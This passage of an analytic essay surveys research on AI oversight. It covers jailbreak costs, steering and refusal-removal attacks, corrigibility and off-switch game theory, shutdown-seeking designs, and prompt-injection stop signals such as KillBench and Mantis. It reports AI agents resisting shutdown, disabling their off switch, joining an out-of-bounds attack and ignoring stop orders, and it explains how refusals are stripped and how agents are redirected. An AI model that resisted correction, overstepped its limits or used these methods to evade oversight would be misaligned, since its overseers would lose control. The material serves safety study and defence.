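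Their cheaper measures include making users register with a credit card, adding hand-written rules and having people audit a random sample of the model's decisions. They found that such measures were not enough in two situations: after a break-in had exposed the model or its data, and when a company shipped the model to users who could take it apart. An open-weight model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the second situation from the day of its release.

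They also thought in 2023 that there was little evidence of malicious attacks on machine learning outside research. That is no longer true for language models, given Anthropic's cases.

More recent evidence supports their point about system design. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

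FAR.AI credits the stronger results to layers of defence that developers had built up over more than a year. These can include filters on the model's inputs and outputs and monitors that read its reasoning before it answers. The test measured each system as a whole, so a well-defended system could still contain a fairly fragile model. It also assumed a low-effort attacker, and $14,000 is a trivial sum for an intelligence service.

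An attacker refused by one model can try another. Keeping a weakness therefore adds less harm while other companies' equally capable models are easier to break, and more harm once those companies have fixed their models. *L* thus depends partly on what other companies do.

Keeping a deliberate weakness in an isolated research model, and out of the public product, would also limit the harm. Gleave mentions a less extreme form of isolation, a sandbox open only to a short list of users. This protects well against outsiders as long as the list stays short. The attack on the evaluation sandbox shows what can happen when a system used to test AI accepts outside material and also holds valuable credentials. Isolation protects less against a disloyal person on the list, and it does not address the helper problem at all, because the helpers have to interact with the main model to train or check it.

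### The alignment paradox

Making a model better behaved could itself create a weakness. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024), an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that alignment training teaches a model to distinguish good behaviour from bad, and that a clearer distinction may be easier to reverse.

When a language model reads a prompt *x*, it produces a long list of numbers, *v*(*x*), from which it then generates an answer. Researchers have found that a change in behaviour often corresponds to a roughly constant shift in those numbers. The column takes the example of a question about Vladimir Putin. The state that leads to a pro-Putin answer is approximately

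*v*⁺(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *C*

where *v*(*x*) leads to a neutral answer and *C*, the "steering vector", is about the same for every prompt. Somebody who can edit the model's internal state can add *C* to get propaganda, or subtract it to push the answer the other way.

A toy calculation shows why better alignment might make this attack easier. Suppose that the states behind good and bad answers form two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, and that the attacker adds the vector from the centre of the good cluster to the centre of the bad one. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, 31% of the states in the good cluster are on the bad side of the midpoint before the attack and 69% are after it. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, the figures are 2% and 98%. The wider gap makes the model more reliable in normal use, but it also makes the attack more likely to succeed.

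Real models only partly fit this picture. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception and power-seeking were among the behaviours easiest to amplify by steering, as the paradox suggests. But it found no correlation between how far apart a vector's two sides were and how well steering worked, which counts against the toy calculation. A more decisive experiment would compare well-aligned and poorly aligned versions of the same model.

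A well-aligned model can clearly have a precise idea of bad behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a multiple-choice test of misalignment. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time. When asked to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that answer 99% of the time. The second instruction was meant to check that the questions were clear, so the 99% result should not be treated as a successful attack. For the paradox to hold, the model must also go from knowing the bad answer to acting on it.

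The best evidence for that further step comes from refusals. In many models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the internal state, and removing this direction stops most refusals while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tested such an edit on several models. Llama-3.3 and GLM-4 refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. But models that had learned about safety in several ways during initial training, from rephrased data and from labels attached to the text, still refused most harmful requests.

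*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation based on a small model, OLMo-2 1B. Refusals in the model's training data tended to begin the same way, and this repetition was associated with refusal being concentrated in a few directions. More varied openings made refusals harder to remove. The fragility therefore seems to come at least partly from repetitive training, which developers can change without making the model less clear about right and wrong.

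The column also applies the paradox to jailbreaks, where the evidence supports it less. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) gave models between one and five chances to produce a harmful answer. The more strongly aligned models did so substantially less often, however many chances they had. Repeated attempts are a mild attack, and a determined attacker might get a different result, but if a strong version of the paradox were true, there should be some sign of the more strongly aligned models producing harmful answers more often.

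Steering also has drawbacks for the attacker. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) found that when developers steer a model toward good behaviour, the benefit grows in proportion to the strength of the steering, while the damage to the model's usefulness grows with the square of that strength. If the same holds for steering toward bad behaviour, an attacker can make a small change with little damage to the model's usefulness, but a large change will ruin the model. Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment*, likewise found steering promising for changing a model's values but less dependable in complicated situations.

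The column describes another attack that needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker gives a well-aligned model slanted text and asks it to remove the slant, and the model complies. After collecting many such pairs, the attacker trains a second model to add slant, then uses it to rewrite the first model's honest answers as propaganda. Better alignment helps the attacker here because it makes the pairs more accurate. But the second model can only change the slant of an existing answer, so this attack won't produce instructions for making a nerve agent if the aligned model refuses to give them.

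The paradox is a real concern for models whose internals an attacker can edit, but a much weaker one for models that stay on a company's servers. There, only people with access to the weights can add or subtract a steering vector, so the developer can use one to study or correct the model while outsiders cannot. That advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

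## The case for making AI accept correction instead of leaving it weak

A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, edit it or switch it off without exploiting any flaw, because the company has access that outsiders lack. The third position in the dispute builds on this kind of control. Its supporters agree that overseers must be able to stop and correct an AI system, but they want the system to respond because the command is legitimate. They prefer commands designed to work only for people entitled to give them, because anyone who learns a trick can use it.

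Proponents of this approach want AI to have corrigibility, which *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) divides into four parts. A corrigible system tolerates and preferably assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

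A jailbreak offers much less than an AI that accepts correction. An overseer who jailbreaks an AI into a confession still has an AI with a motive to hide things and to fix the vulnerability that the jailbreak used. Soares and colleagues thought it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compared building one to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They also objected to penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods that the penalty did not cover.

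That is a good reason not to rely on a weakness, but it doesn't make one worthless. In the earlier inequality, corrigibility is meant to lower *p*, the chance that the AI acts against its overseers. If it worked, overseers would have little need for a weakness. If it failed and nobody noticed, they might still find a jailbreak useful.

### Control as a security problem

In *control and security*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that controlling an AI and securing it pose basically the same problems. He expects the technical difficulties to appear first in security, because attackers will deliberately create the situations in which an AI fails. For example, a slight difference between an AI's values and human values is most likely to cause trouble when somebody is looking for a way to exploit it.

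On this view, a jailbreak that overseers keep for emergencies is an unfixed vulnerability, but not all human leverage is a flaw. For example, a computer is not insecure merely because its administrator can log in and shut it down. Christiano wrote that the main thing was for AI systems to be effective while people kept effective control over their future behaviour.

One commenter doubted that control problems would generally show up as security problems first, and gave the example of an AI that fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outside attackers would have trouble finding the password, so years of attacks might never expose the fault. The AI might be better able to trigger the failure than they are.

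Another commenter said that defenders can secure a computer system by proving it secure or by finding its holes before an attacker does, but that the second method won't work against an attacker even slightly smarter than they are. Christiano hoped to make harmful inputs steadily harder to find, but said he was not close to a solution. Security work can therefore protect overseers' control against people of ordinary skill, but it is less certain to protect it against a very capable AI, so researchers have also looked for ways to leave the AI with no motive to resist.

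### The off-switch game

An AI might resist shutdown even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival, because it can't achieve most goals once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a simple model in which a robot has a good reason to leave its off switch alone.

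The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. It wants what is good for the human, but only the human knows *U*. The robot can act without consulting the human, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* under the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

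Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that *U* is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −20. Its options are worth

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to a rational human is never the worse choice, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whatever the robot believes about *U*. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, deferring is strictly better than the alternatives.

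The robot benefits from the switch because the human's decision gives it information about *U*. A bolt of lightning could also turn the robot off, but it would do so whether the robot's action was good or bad, so the robot would have good reason to avoid it.

A jailbreak is likely to stop working once an AI is clever enough to recognize it. In this game, a cleverer robot would still defer, because deferring is the best choice. That depends on the robot being unsure what the human wants and on the human being a good judge.

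### When the wrong person is at the switch

The game assumes that the person at the switch is the robot's real overseer. An invented extension drops that assumption. Let *r* be the probability that the person is an attacker who always chooses wrongly, blocking the action when it is good and allowing it when it is bad. With an attacker at the switch, deferring is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Overall it is worth

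(1 − *r*) × 6 + *r* × (−8) = 6 − 14*r*

This is positive only while *r* is below 3/7, or about 43%. This condition is a special case of a result in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which allows for an "anti-rational" human who always picks the worse option. The paper is concerned with irrationality, but the same arithmetic applies to malice.

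When *r* is above 3/7 in this example, the robot's best choice is to switch itself off, which is at least safe. The result is more worrying if the robot is more confident in its action. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Acting at once is now worth 4, and deferring is worth 8 − 12*r*. When *r* is above 1/3, the robot's best choice is to disable the switch and act.

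A switch that impostors can easily use might give even a well-meaning robot a reason to escape oversight, so people who want corrigible AI also have to care about attackers.

Much of the danger comes from letting the attacker approve bad actions. If the attacker could only stop the robot, deferring in the first example would be worth 6 − 6*r*, which never falls below zero. In the second example, the robot would keep deferring until *r* reached a half instead of a third.

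Genuine overseers also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake and allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

A human with a β close to zero judges almost perfectly, and one with a very large β chooses almost at random. If β is 10, the human allows the +10 action about 73% of the time and the −20 action about 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4 in the first example, down from 6 but still better than the alternatives. If the human instead allows each action half the time, deferring is worth −1.

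They then derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²*S* − |μ|*K*

Here Δ is how much better deferring is than the best alternative, *S* is how sharply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with the action's value, and *K* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if Δ is positive. Uncertainty (a large σ²) and a discerning human (a large *S*) favour deferring, while a robot that is confident in its estimate and overseen by an erratic human has reason not to defer. Sometimes it shouldn't defer, as when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and the toddler could switch it off.

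Developers can't solve the problem by making a robot unsure about everything, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. But the robot does need some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with none will disable its off switch if the human is less than fully rational.

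*The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that, even inside this framework, an agent with mistaken beliefs about a person's rationality or values can resist correction. Soares and colleagues had described a similar danger a year before the off-switch game. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The AI might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would be unsure what satisfies people but would not doubt the mistaken goal of maximising their satisfaction.

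The human may also know less than the AI. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a person who wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and their values are as follows.

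| | Program for old system | Program for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission, the person does best by saying yes only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new program, the average payoff is 7/4. The AI therefore does better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational human, even though both want the same thing.

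If the AI could tell the person everything it knew, it could always defer without loss. However, Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate only a little, sometimes makes the AI defer less.

### Making the AI indifferent to the button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposes a different approach that does not depend on the AI trusting anyone's judgement. He imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat might fail, because a clever AI could try to take control of the detonator, the explosives or the guard. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

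Soares and colleagues considered an agent with a shutdown button. The agent scores outcomes by its ordinary goals until somebody presses the button, and by a separate set of shutdown goals afterwards. If shutting down scores less than carrying on, the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown. If it scores more, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

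The remedy is a correction term, which the agent receives on top of *U*ₛ if somebody presses the button:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*]

Here *a* is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The first part of the formula compensates the agent for what it would have gained by continuing, and the second cancels what it expects to gain from shutting down.

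Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it continues and 5 if it shuts down. The correction *f* adds 95 points to the shutdown score, so the agent expects 100 either way. If blocking the button lowered its score by 1 point, it would expect 99 either way. The agent therefore never gains by resisting, or by provoking a shutdown in a way that sets back its ordinary goals. After somebody presses the button, the agent can no longer change *f*, so it does best to follow its shutdown goals and turn off.

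Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with this elegant approach. One is that the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which makes some bad bets look good. In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give it the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin.

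An arm and a coin are harmless, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless it gets lucky. If it could not reach the shutdown button, it might commit in advance to doing something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button.

The agent is also careless about whether its own switch works. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a stop order would lower the agent's score by a tenth of a point, while machines that kept running after a shutdown would be a disaster worth −1,000. The agent's options look like this, with invented numbers.

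| | Score if not pressed | Shutdown score if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the stop order | 99.9 | 5 | 94.9 | 99.9 |
| Machines ignore it | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves the machines uncontrolled to save a tenth of a point because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this problem but still leads agents to take bad gambles.

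The machinery example matters more now that AI agents often hand work to other agents, as one did on a large scale during the Hugging Face attack. An agent that stops on command is of limited use if its helpers carry on. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) similarly points out that limited tests of individual components do not guarantee that a whole system can be corrected. A proper test would need agents that create successors, so that overseers could see whether a shutdown order reached the successors.

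It isn't obvious what a shutdown order should require. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped its controls at once, but if it dismantled everything first, part of it could keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory solution, even for their small model.

### An AI with the goal of shutting down

Developers could make shutdown an AI's main goal instead of making the AI indifferent to it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defended this idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, and Conitzer (2026) developed it in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Developers would make it hard for the AI to shut itself down and give it useful work as a second-best goal. An AI of modest ability would do the work because it couldn't reach the off switch, while a dangerously capable one would reach the switch and turn itself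 off.

Conitzer proposes placing the AI inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one just weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities could break out. They put a simple off button between the two. They might also set up a website that shuts the AI down after a single visit. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet could then achieve its main goal immediately by visiting it, and would have no need to do anything else there.

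An AI given the goal of shutting down is supposed to exploit a weakness planted in its sandbox. Conitzer describes this as a tripwire that the AI would try to set off. That is an advantage over an ordinary honeypot, which a deceptive AI has reason to avoid. But it works only if the AI really has the goal of shutting down, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the method doesn't help against a treacherous turn.

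Even an AI with the right goal might pursue it badly. It could shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stayed off. Developers can ask for a quick and graceful shutdown, but specifying exactly what that means is hard. An AI trained to finish every task might delay its shutdown until it had completed the second-best goal, and make major changes in the world to do so.

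Soares and colleagues had objected more directly that an AI which wants to be off has a reason to manipulate or frighten people into pressing the switch. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers would notice, turn it off and design a better environment for the next version. For example, developers might respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which first cuts the AI's computing power until it can do very little, so that misbehaving would be a poor way to reach its goal. The reply is reasonable for Goldstein and Robinson's example, an AI that produces disturbing pictures, but much weaker if the AI's first attempt to alarm people is a serious cyberattack.

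People could also defeat the scheme. After a shutdown, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and start again, and keep doing so until its AI could do real damage before finding the button. Or people might come to depend on an AI for years before it discovered how to turn itself off.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
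2. Developers will try out an AI between those two levels before they try a more capable one.
3. That AI will immediately escape and press the button.
4. Developers will then stop building more capable AI.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but Conitzer acknowledges that they are strong. A sudden jump in ability would violate the second, and commercial competition could easily violate the fourth.

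The proposal also falls short of corrigibility. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down. Their design in effect rewards the AI for its work with a chance to shut down. An attacker who could convincingly offer the same reward might get the AI to work for them, so the shutdown goal could itself be an exploitable weakness.

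### What correction costs

All these schemes make an AI less useful in some way, so it matters how likely an AI is to resist correction without them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some current models have resisted shutdown in experiments but doubts that this shows they would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. He compares an AI with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it when asked. Even if a theorem correctly describes what an agent would choose if left to itself, the agent may act differently after an urgent request to stop.

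Such a request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, as in the off-switch game. Thorstad argues that an AI would have to be badly confused about human wishes, or largely indifferent to them, to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The Hugging Face agents are a partial counterexample, since many joined an attack they knew was out of bounds. But nobody had asked them to stop, so the incident doesn't show that they would have refused to.

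Thorstad also examines a method that trains agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one, so that they have no reason to prolong their operation. Researchers tested it on agents that collected coins in a simple grid and could press a button to extend the game. An ordinary agent presses the button if it can collect more coins that way. An agent trained with this method extends the game only half the time, however many coins it gives up. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long game 100, it would average 50.5 coins instead of 100. Developers might accept that loss if shutdown resistance were a likely cause of disaster, but they would have little reason to otherwise.

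### Impostors

An AI that obeys its overseers may also obey anyone it mistakes for an overseer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. Claude's response to its refusal string was submissive in this sense, since the string worked for anyone who pasted it in. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, building an agent that accepts legitimate correction but refuses misuse is an unsolved problem.

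Part of the problem is deciding who has legitimate authority to correct an agent. It may answer to its developer, the company that deploys it, its operator and its user, who may want different things. Engineering can't settle which of them should be able to stop the agent, restart it or change its goals.

Once people have decided who may correct an AI system, authentication can help the system recognize their orders. An overseer can sign an order digitally with a private key, and the system can check the signature with a matching public key. The public key can verify signatures but not create them, so neither the AI nor a thief who copied all its files could forge an order.

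The off-switch example shows how much this could help. If half the people who try to use the switch are attackers, *r* is 50% and deferring is worth 6 − 14 × 0.5 = −1. Suppose a check turns away 95% of attackers and no genuine overseers, and the robot stays off whenever someone fails it. Among the people who pass, the share of attackers is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 4.8%

Deferring to someone who has passed is then worth about 5.3, close to its value of 6 when the overseer is certainly genuine.

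The strongest argument for preferring corrigibility to a weakness is that developers can attach a check to a command but not to an ordinary jailbreak, which works on the model directly no matter who types it. Against a jailbreak, they can at most control who has access to the model.

A single key can still be stolen or lost, so overseers could share authority. Suppose three people each hold a key, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency. These figures are invented.

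| Rule | Chance that thieves can give the order | Chance that overseers can give it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One key exists | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three keys | 14% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.7% | 97% |

Requiring two of the three keys is better than relying on one key in both respects. This rule would suit orders to restart the system, change its goals or remove its safeguards, which could do great harm in the wrong hands. Any one key might be enough to stop the system, since a false stop usually does less damage and a delayed stop could be disastrous. If the AI runs a hospital's equipment, however, a false stop could kill someone, so two keys might be better for that order too.

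The risks will rarely be fully independent. One fraudulent email could fool three key holders in the same office, and one employer could pressure all of them. Sharing authority works better if the key holders belong to different organisations, although that may slow them down.

Authentication also doesn't make a rebellious AI obey, so the software that checks the order and cuts the power has to sit outside the model, where the model can't alter it. Authentication doesn't stop prompt injection either, because an attacker who can steer an agent with text on a web page doesn't need to forge an order. A corrigible system still needs adversarial robustness for everything it reads that isn't a command.

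A valid signature shows only that somebody used the right key. The key holder may be dishonest, which is a separate danger, or honest but mistaken. An AI could persuade an honest overseer to sign a bad order, and the order would pass every check. Authentication can't prevent this, which is why Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility also rules out manipulating the people in charge.

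## Can a stop signal halt harmful agents and spare the rest?

Only someone with a key can use an authenticated off switch. Suppose a shop owner finds that a stranger's AI agent is collecting customers' personal details from the shop's website. The owner has no key to that agent, and may not know who runs it or which model it uses. But the owner controls the pages the agent reads, and so can send it a stop message through prompt injection.

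The message would have to stop harmful agents without stopping harmless ones, which may be visiting the same shop to compare prices or reorder printer ink. The owner wants to keep their business.

### Stop messages in web pages

KillBench, a benchmark for messages of this kind, was first posted in November 2025 and has since been revised. It ran AI agents on seven sandboxed websites and gave them 550 harmful prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of misuse, including cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data, and used ten known jailbreak styles to get the agent to accept the task. The stop message was on the second page the agent visited.

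The developers compared four messages:

- a fake order, which they wrote by hand to look as if it came from the system running the agent
- a legal notice, which banned automated visitors and cited real computer-misuse laws
- a gibberish string, which an algorithm had constructed to make one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, refuse requests
- AutoGuard, a text in a part of the page that human visitors don't see. A language model wrote candidates, and a learning algorithm chose the one out of 100 that worked best on a panel of models, none of which appeared in the final test.

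They also tested an ordinary web agent, one that could look at pictures of the page, and one whose operator had instructed it to ignore stop signals. Each ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. A fourth agent used a version of Qwen3.5 without its safety training.

A run counted as a halt only if the agent refused when it saw the message or at its next step, and did not resume the task. The main measure, the conditional halt rate, leaves out runs in which the agent refused before the message could have had any effect. For example, the ordinary agent on GPT-5.2 refused at the start in 25.09% of runs and halted at the fake order in another 72.38%. Its conditional halt rate was therefore 72.38 / (100 − 25.09), or about 96.6%.

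### Which agents stopped

AutoGuard reached the highest conditional halt rate, 98.11%, against the picture-reading agent on Grok-4.3. Across the thirteen combinations of agent and model, AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the fake order 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the gibberish string 3.7%. The developers ran each combination only once, so the small gap between AutoGuard and the fake order is little evidence that AutoGuard works better.

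The averages matter more to a website owner than the best result, because the owner can't choose which model a harmful agent uses. Averaged over the four messages, the halt rate was 46.2% for agents on GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for agents on Gemma 4.

| Agent | AutoGuard | Fake order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.8% | 62.9% |
| Also sees pictures of the page | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Has orders to ignore stop signals | 16.4% | 7.7% |
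| Has no safety training | 39.5% | 36.4% |

The sharp fall in the third row is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stop a deliberately harmful agent, because an operator who expects stop messages can easily add an instruction to ignore them. On Grok-4.3, this instruction cut the share of all harmful runs that the fake order halted from 85% to 6%. The share that AutoGuard halted fell less, from 71% to 31%.

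The result for the model without safety training looks more encouraging at first. Removing that training changes how a model responds to users' requests, but apparently preserves much of its tendency to follow text that looks like an instruction from its developers. The legal notice, which relies on a respect for law that the model no longer had, halted 0.16% of its runs.

However, AutoGuard's average of 39.5% combines very different results across tasks. The developers had tuned it on three milder kinds of misuse, such as collecting personal data. Against the same model, it halted only 14% of runs in the cybercrime scenario, 8% for illegal activity, 2% for harassment and none for bias. The fake order did better in all four, halting between 16% and 48% of runs. A site owner worried about serious crime should therefore expect AutoGuard to halt a smaller share of runs than its average, at least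 against a model of this kind.

Some of the agents would have stopped without any message. With no message on the page, GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the harmful prompts and Grok-4.3 completed 92.7%. When the ordinary agents met the fake order, these figures fell to 2.5% and 10%. The order therefore lowered the completion rate by about 83 percentage points for Grok-4.3 but only about 35 for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 had the higher conditional halt rate. That rate probably includes some refusals that GPT-5.2 would have made anyway.

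Even this comparison is rough. GPT-5.2 continued to the end in 57.6% of runs with the gibberish string, more than with no message. A string that rarely works is unlikely to have encouraged the model to continue, so chance or some difference between the two sets of runs may explain part of the gap.

KillBench also assumes that the agent reads the message. A real agent may never open the page, or its software may pass only part of the page to the model. If half of all harmful agents read the message and half of those halt, the message stops a quarter of them. The benchmark covers only web agents, so it provides no direct evidence about agents that run code or control robots. It also doesn't measure whether the agents that carried on did any harm.

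### What harmless agents lose

The developers then tested the messages on 250 harmless tasks, using GPT-5.2. Without a message, the agent completed 78.66% of them. Every message reduced this figure substantially.

| Message | Harmful runs halted | Harmless tasks completed | Useful work lost per unit of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% | 1.13 |
| Fake order | 52.90% | 0.80% | 1.47 |
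| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% | 2.42 |
| Gibberish string | 6.12% | 48.39% | 4.95 |

The last column divides the fall in harmless success by the share of harmful runs halted. For AutoGuard, this is

(78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 ≈ 1.13

Each percentage point of halting came with a loss of 1.13 percentage points of useful work. The gibberish string spared more harmless tasks than any other signal, but only because it was weak. It halted very few harmful runs, and useful work still fell by about 30 percentage points.

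The halting figures are averages over three agents, including the one with orders to ignore stop signals. Without that agent, AutoGuard halted about 68% of GPT-5.2's harmful runs, and the ratio of useful work lost to harmful work prevented falls to about 0.83. That is better, but the message still stopped nearly as much useful work as harmful work.

A ratio near 1 might sound tolerable if stopping a crime matters more than finishing an errand. But it applies only if harmful and harmless agents are equally common, and on most websites harmful ones are presumably rare. Let *h* be the share of visiting agents that are harmful. The number of harmless tasks lost for each harmful run halted is then

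1.13 × (1 − *h*) / *h*

If 10% of the agents are harmful, the site loses about 10 harmless tasks for each harmful run it halts. If 1% are harmful, it loses about 112. The owner might accept that loss if the harmful agents were emptying bank accounts, but probably not if they were posting rude comments. This lost work is part of *C*, the routine harm in the earlier inequality, and it could easily outweigh the benefit of the signal.

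The messages are unselective because agents respond to them whatever task they are doing. The fake order and the legal notice are plain demands to stop. AutoGuard's winning text also demanded refusal whatever the task. The method for choosing it favoured texts that persuaded an agent its task was illegitimate, which might have made the text more selective, but a harmless agent could be persuaded too.

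KillBench suggests placing a message only where an agent could do most harm, such as on pages for payments, account settings or bulk downloads. That should raise *h* on those pages. But an agent paying a customer's electricity bill also has to open the payment page, so the message would stop some of the site's most useful visitors too. A better message would state a condition that the agent could check against its own task. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and a harmful agent might misjudge its task or have instructions to describe it as harmless.

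### Anyone can post the message

An unconditional stop signal can also be used to deny service, making a system unavailable to the people who rely on it. If reading a message is enough to halt an agent, anyone who can get the agent to read that message can halt it. A hotel owner could put the message in a review of a rival hotel to stop booking agents before they make a reservation. This would not require deceiving the agent about the rival or stealing anything from the agent's user.

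The fake order and the legal notice stopped nearly all harmless work, which KillBench describes as a denial of service rather than a kill switch. KillBench assumes that the site's operator inserts the message, but many sites also publish text from customers, advertisers and strangers, so a saboteur could insert one too. A message that stops ordinary agents more reliably would be more useful to that saboteur.

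Honest operators also have a good reason to make their agents ignore the message, since it can make those agents repeatedly abandon errands. They can add the same instruction that protects a harmful agent, or filter the message out before the model reads it. Once enough operators have done this, the signal may halt only agents whose operators are careless. Some of those agents will be dangerous, but operators planning a crime will probably have added a filter by then.

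The developers see stop messages as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may do. Agents could then distinguish the site's own rules from a stranger's review, which would protect honest agents from impostors. But a criminal could remove the software that enforced the rules.

### Waiting for an attack

Another approach is to send the message only to agents that have already done something suspicious. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that uses prompt injection against AI agents that break into computers. The defender sets up a decoy service with an obvious flaw next to the real services. When an agent exploits the flaw, the decoy's reply includes hidden instructions, so agents that leave the decoy alone never receive them.

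Mantis does more than tell an intruding agent to stop. One version leads the agent into an endless set of fake folders, where the agent wastes its operator's money looking for a file that doesn't exist. The other gets the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's computer. Pasquini and colleagues found that instructions worked better when they seemed to help the agent finish its break-in than when they told it to forget its previous orders.

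The researchers tested three hacking agents, running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice computers with simple flaws. Without Mantis, the strongest agent broke in 56 times out of 60. With Mantis running, the agents broke in less than 3% of the time, and Mantis succeeded in about 95% of all runs. The researchers picked easy targets because an agent that can quickly break into the real service has less need to try the decoy. Most of Mantis's failures occurred when an agent couldn't exploit the decoy, gave up and moved on.

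The results are impressive, but the models are two years old and the agents had no special protection against the trick. Pasquini and colleagues also concede that the method depends on attackers' models remaining vulnerable to prompt injection.

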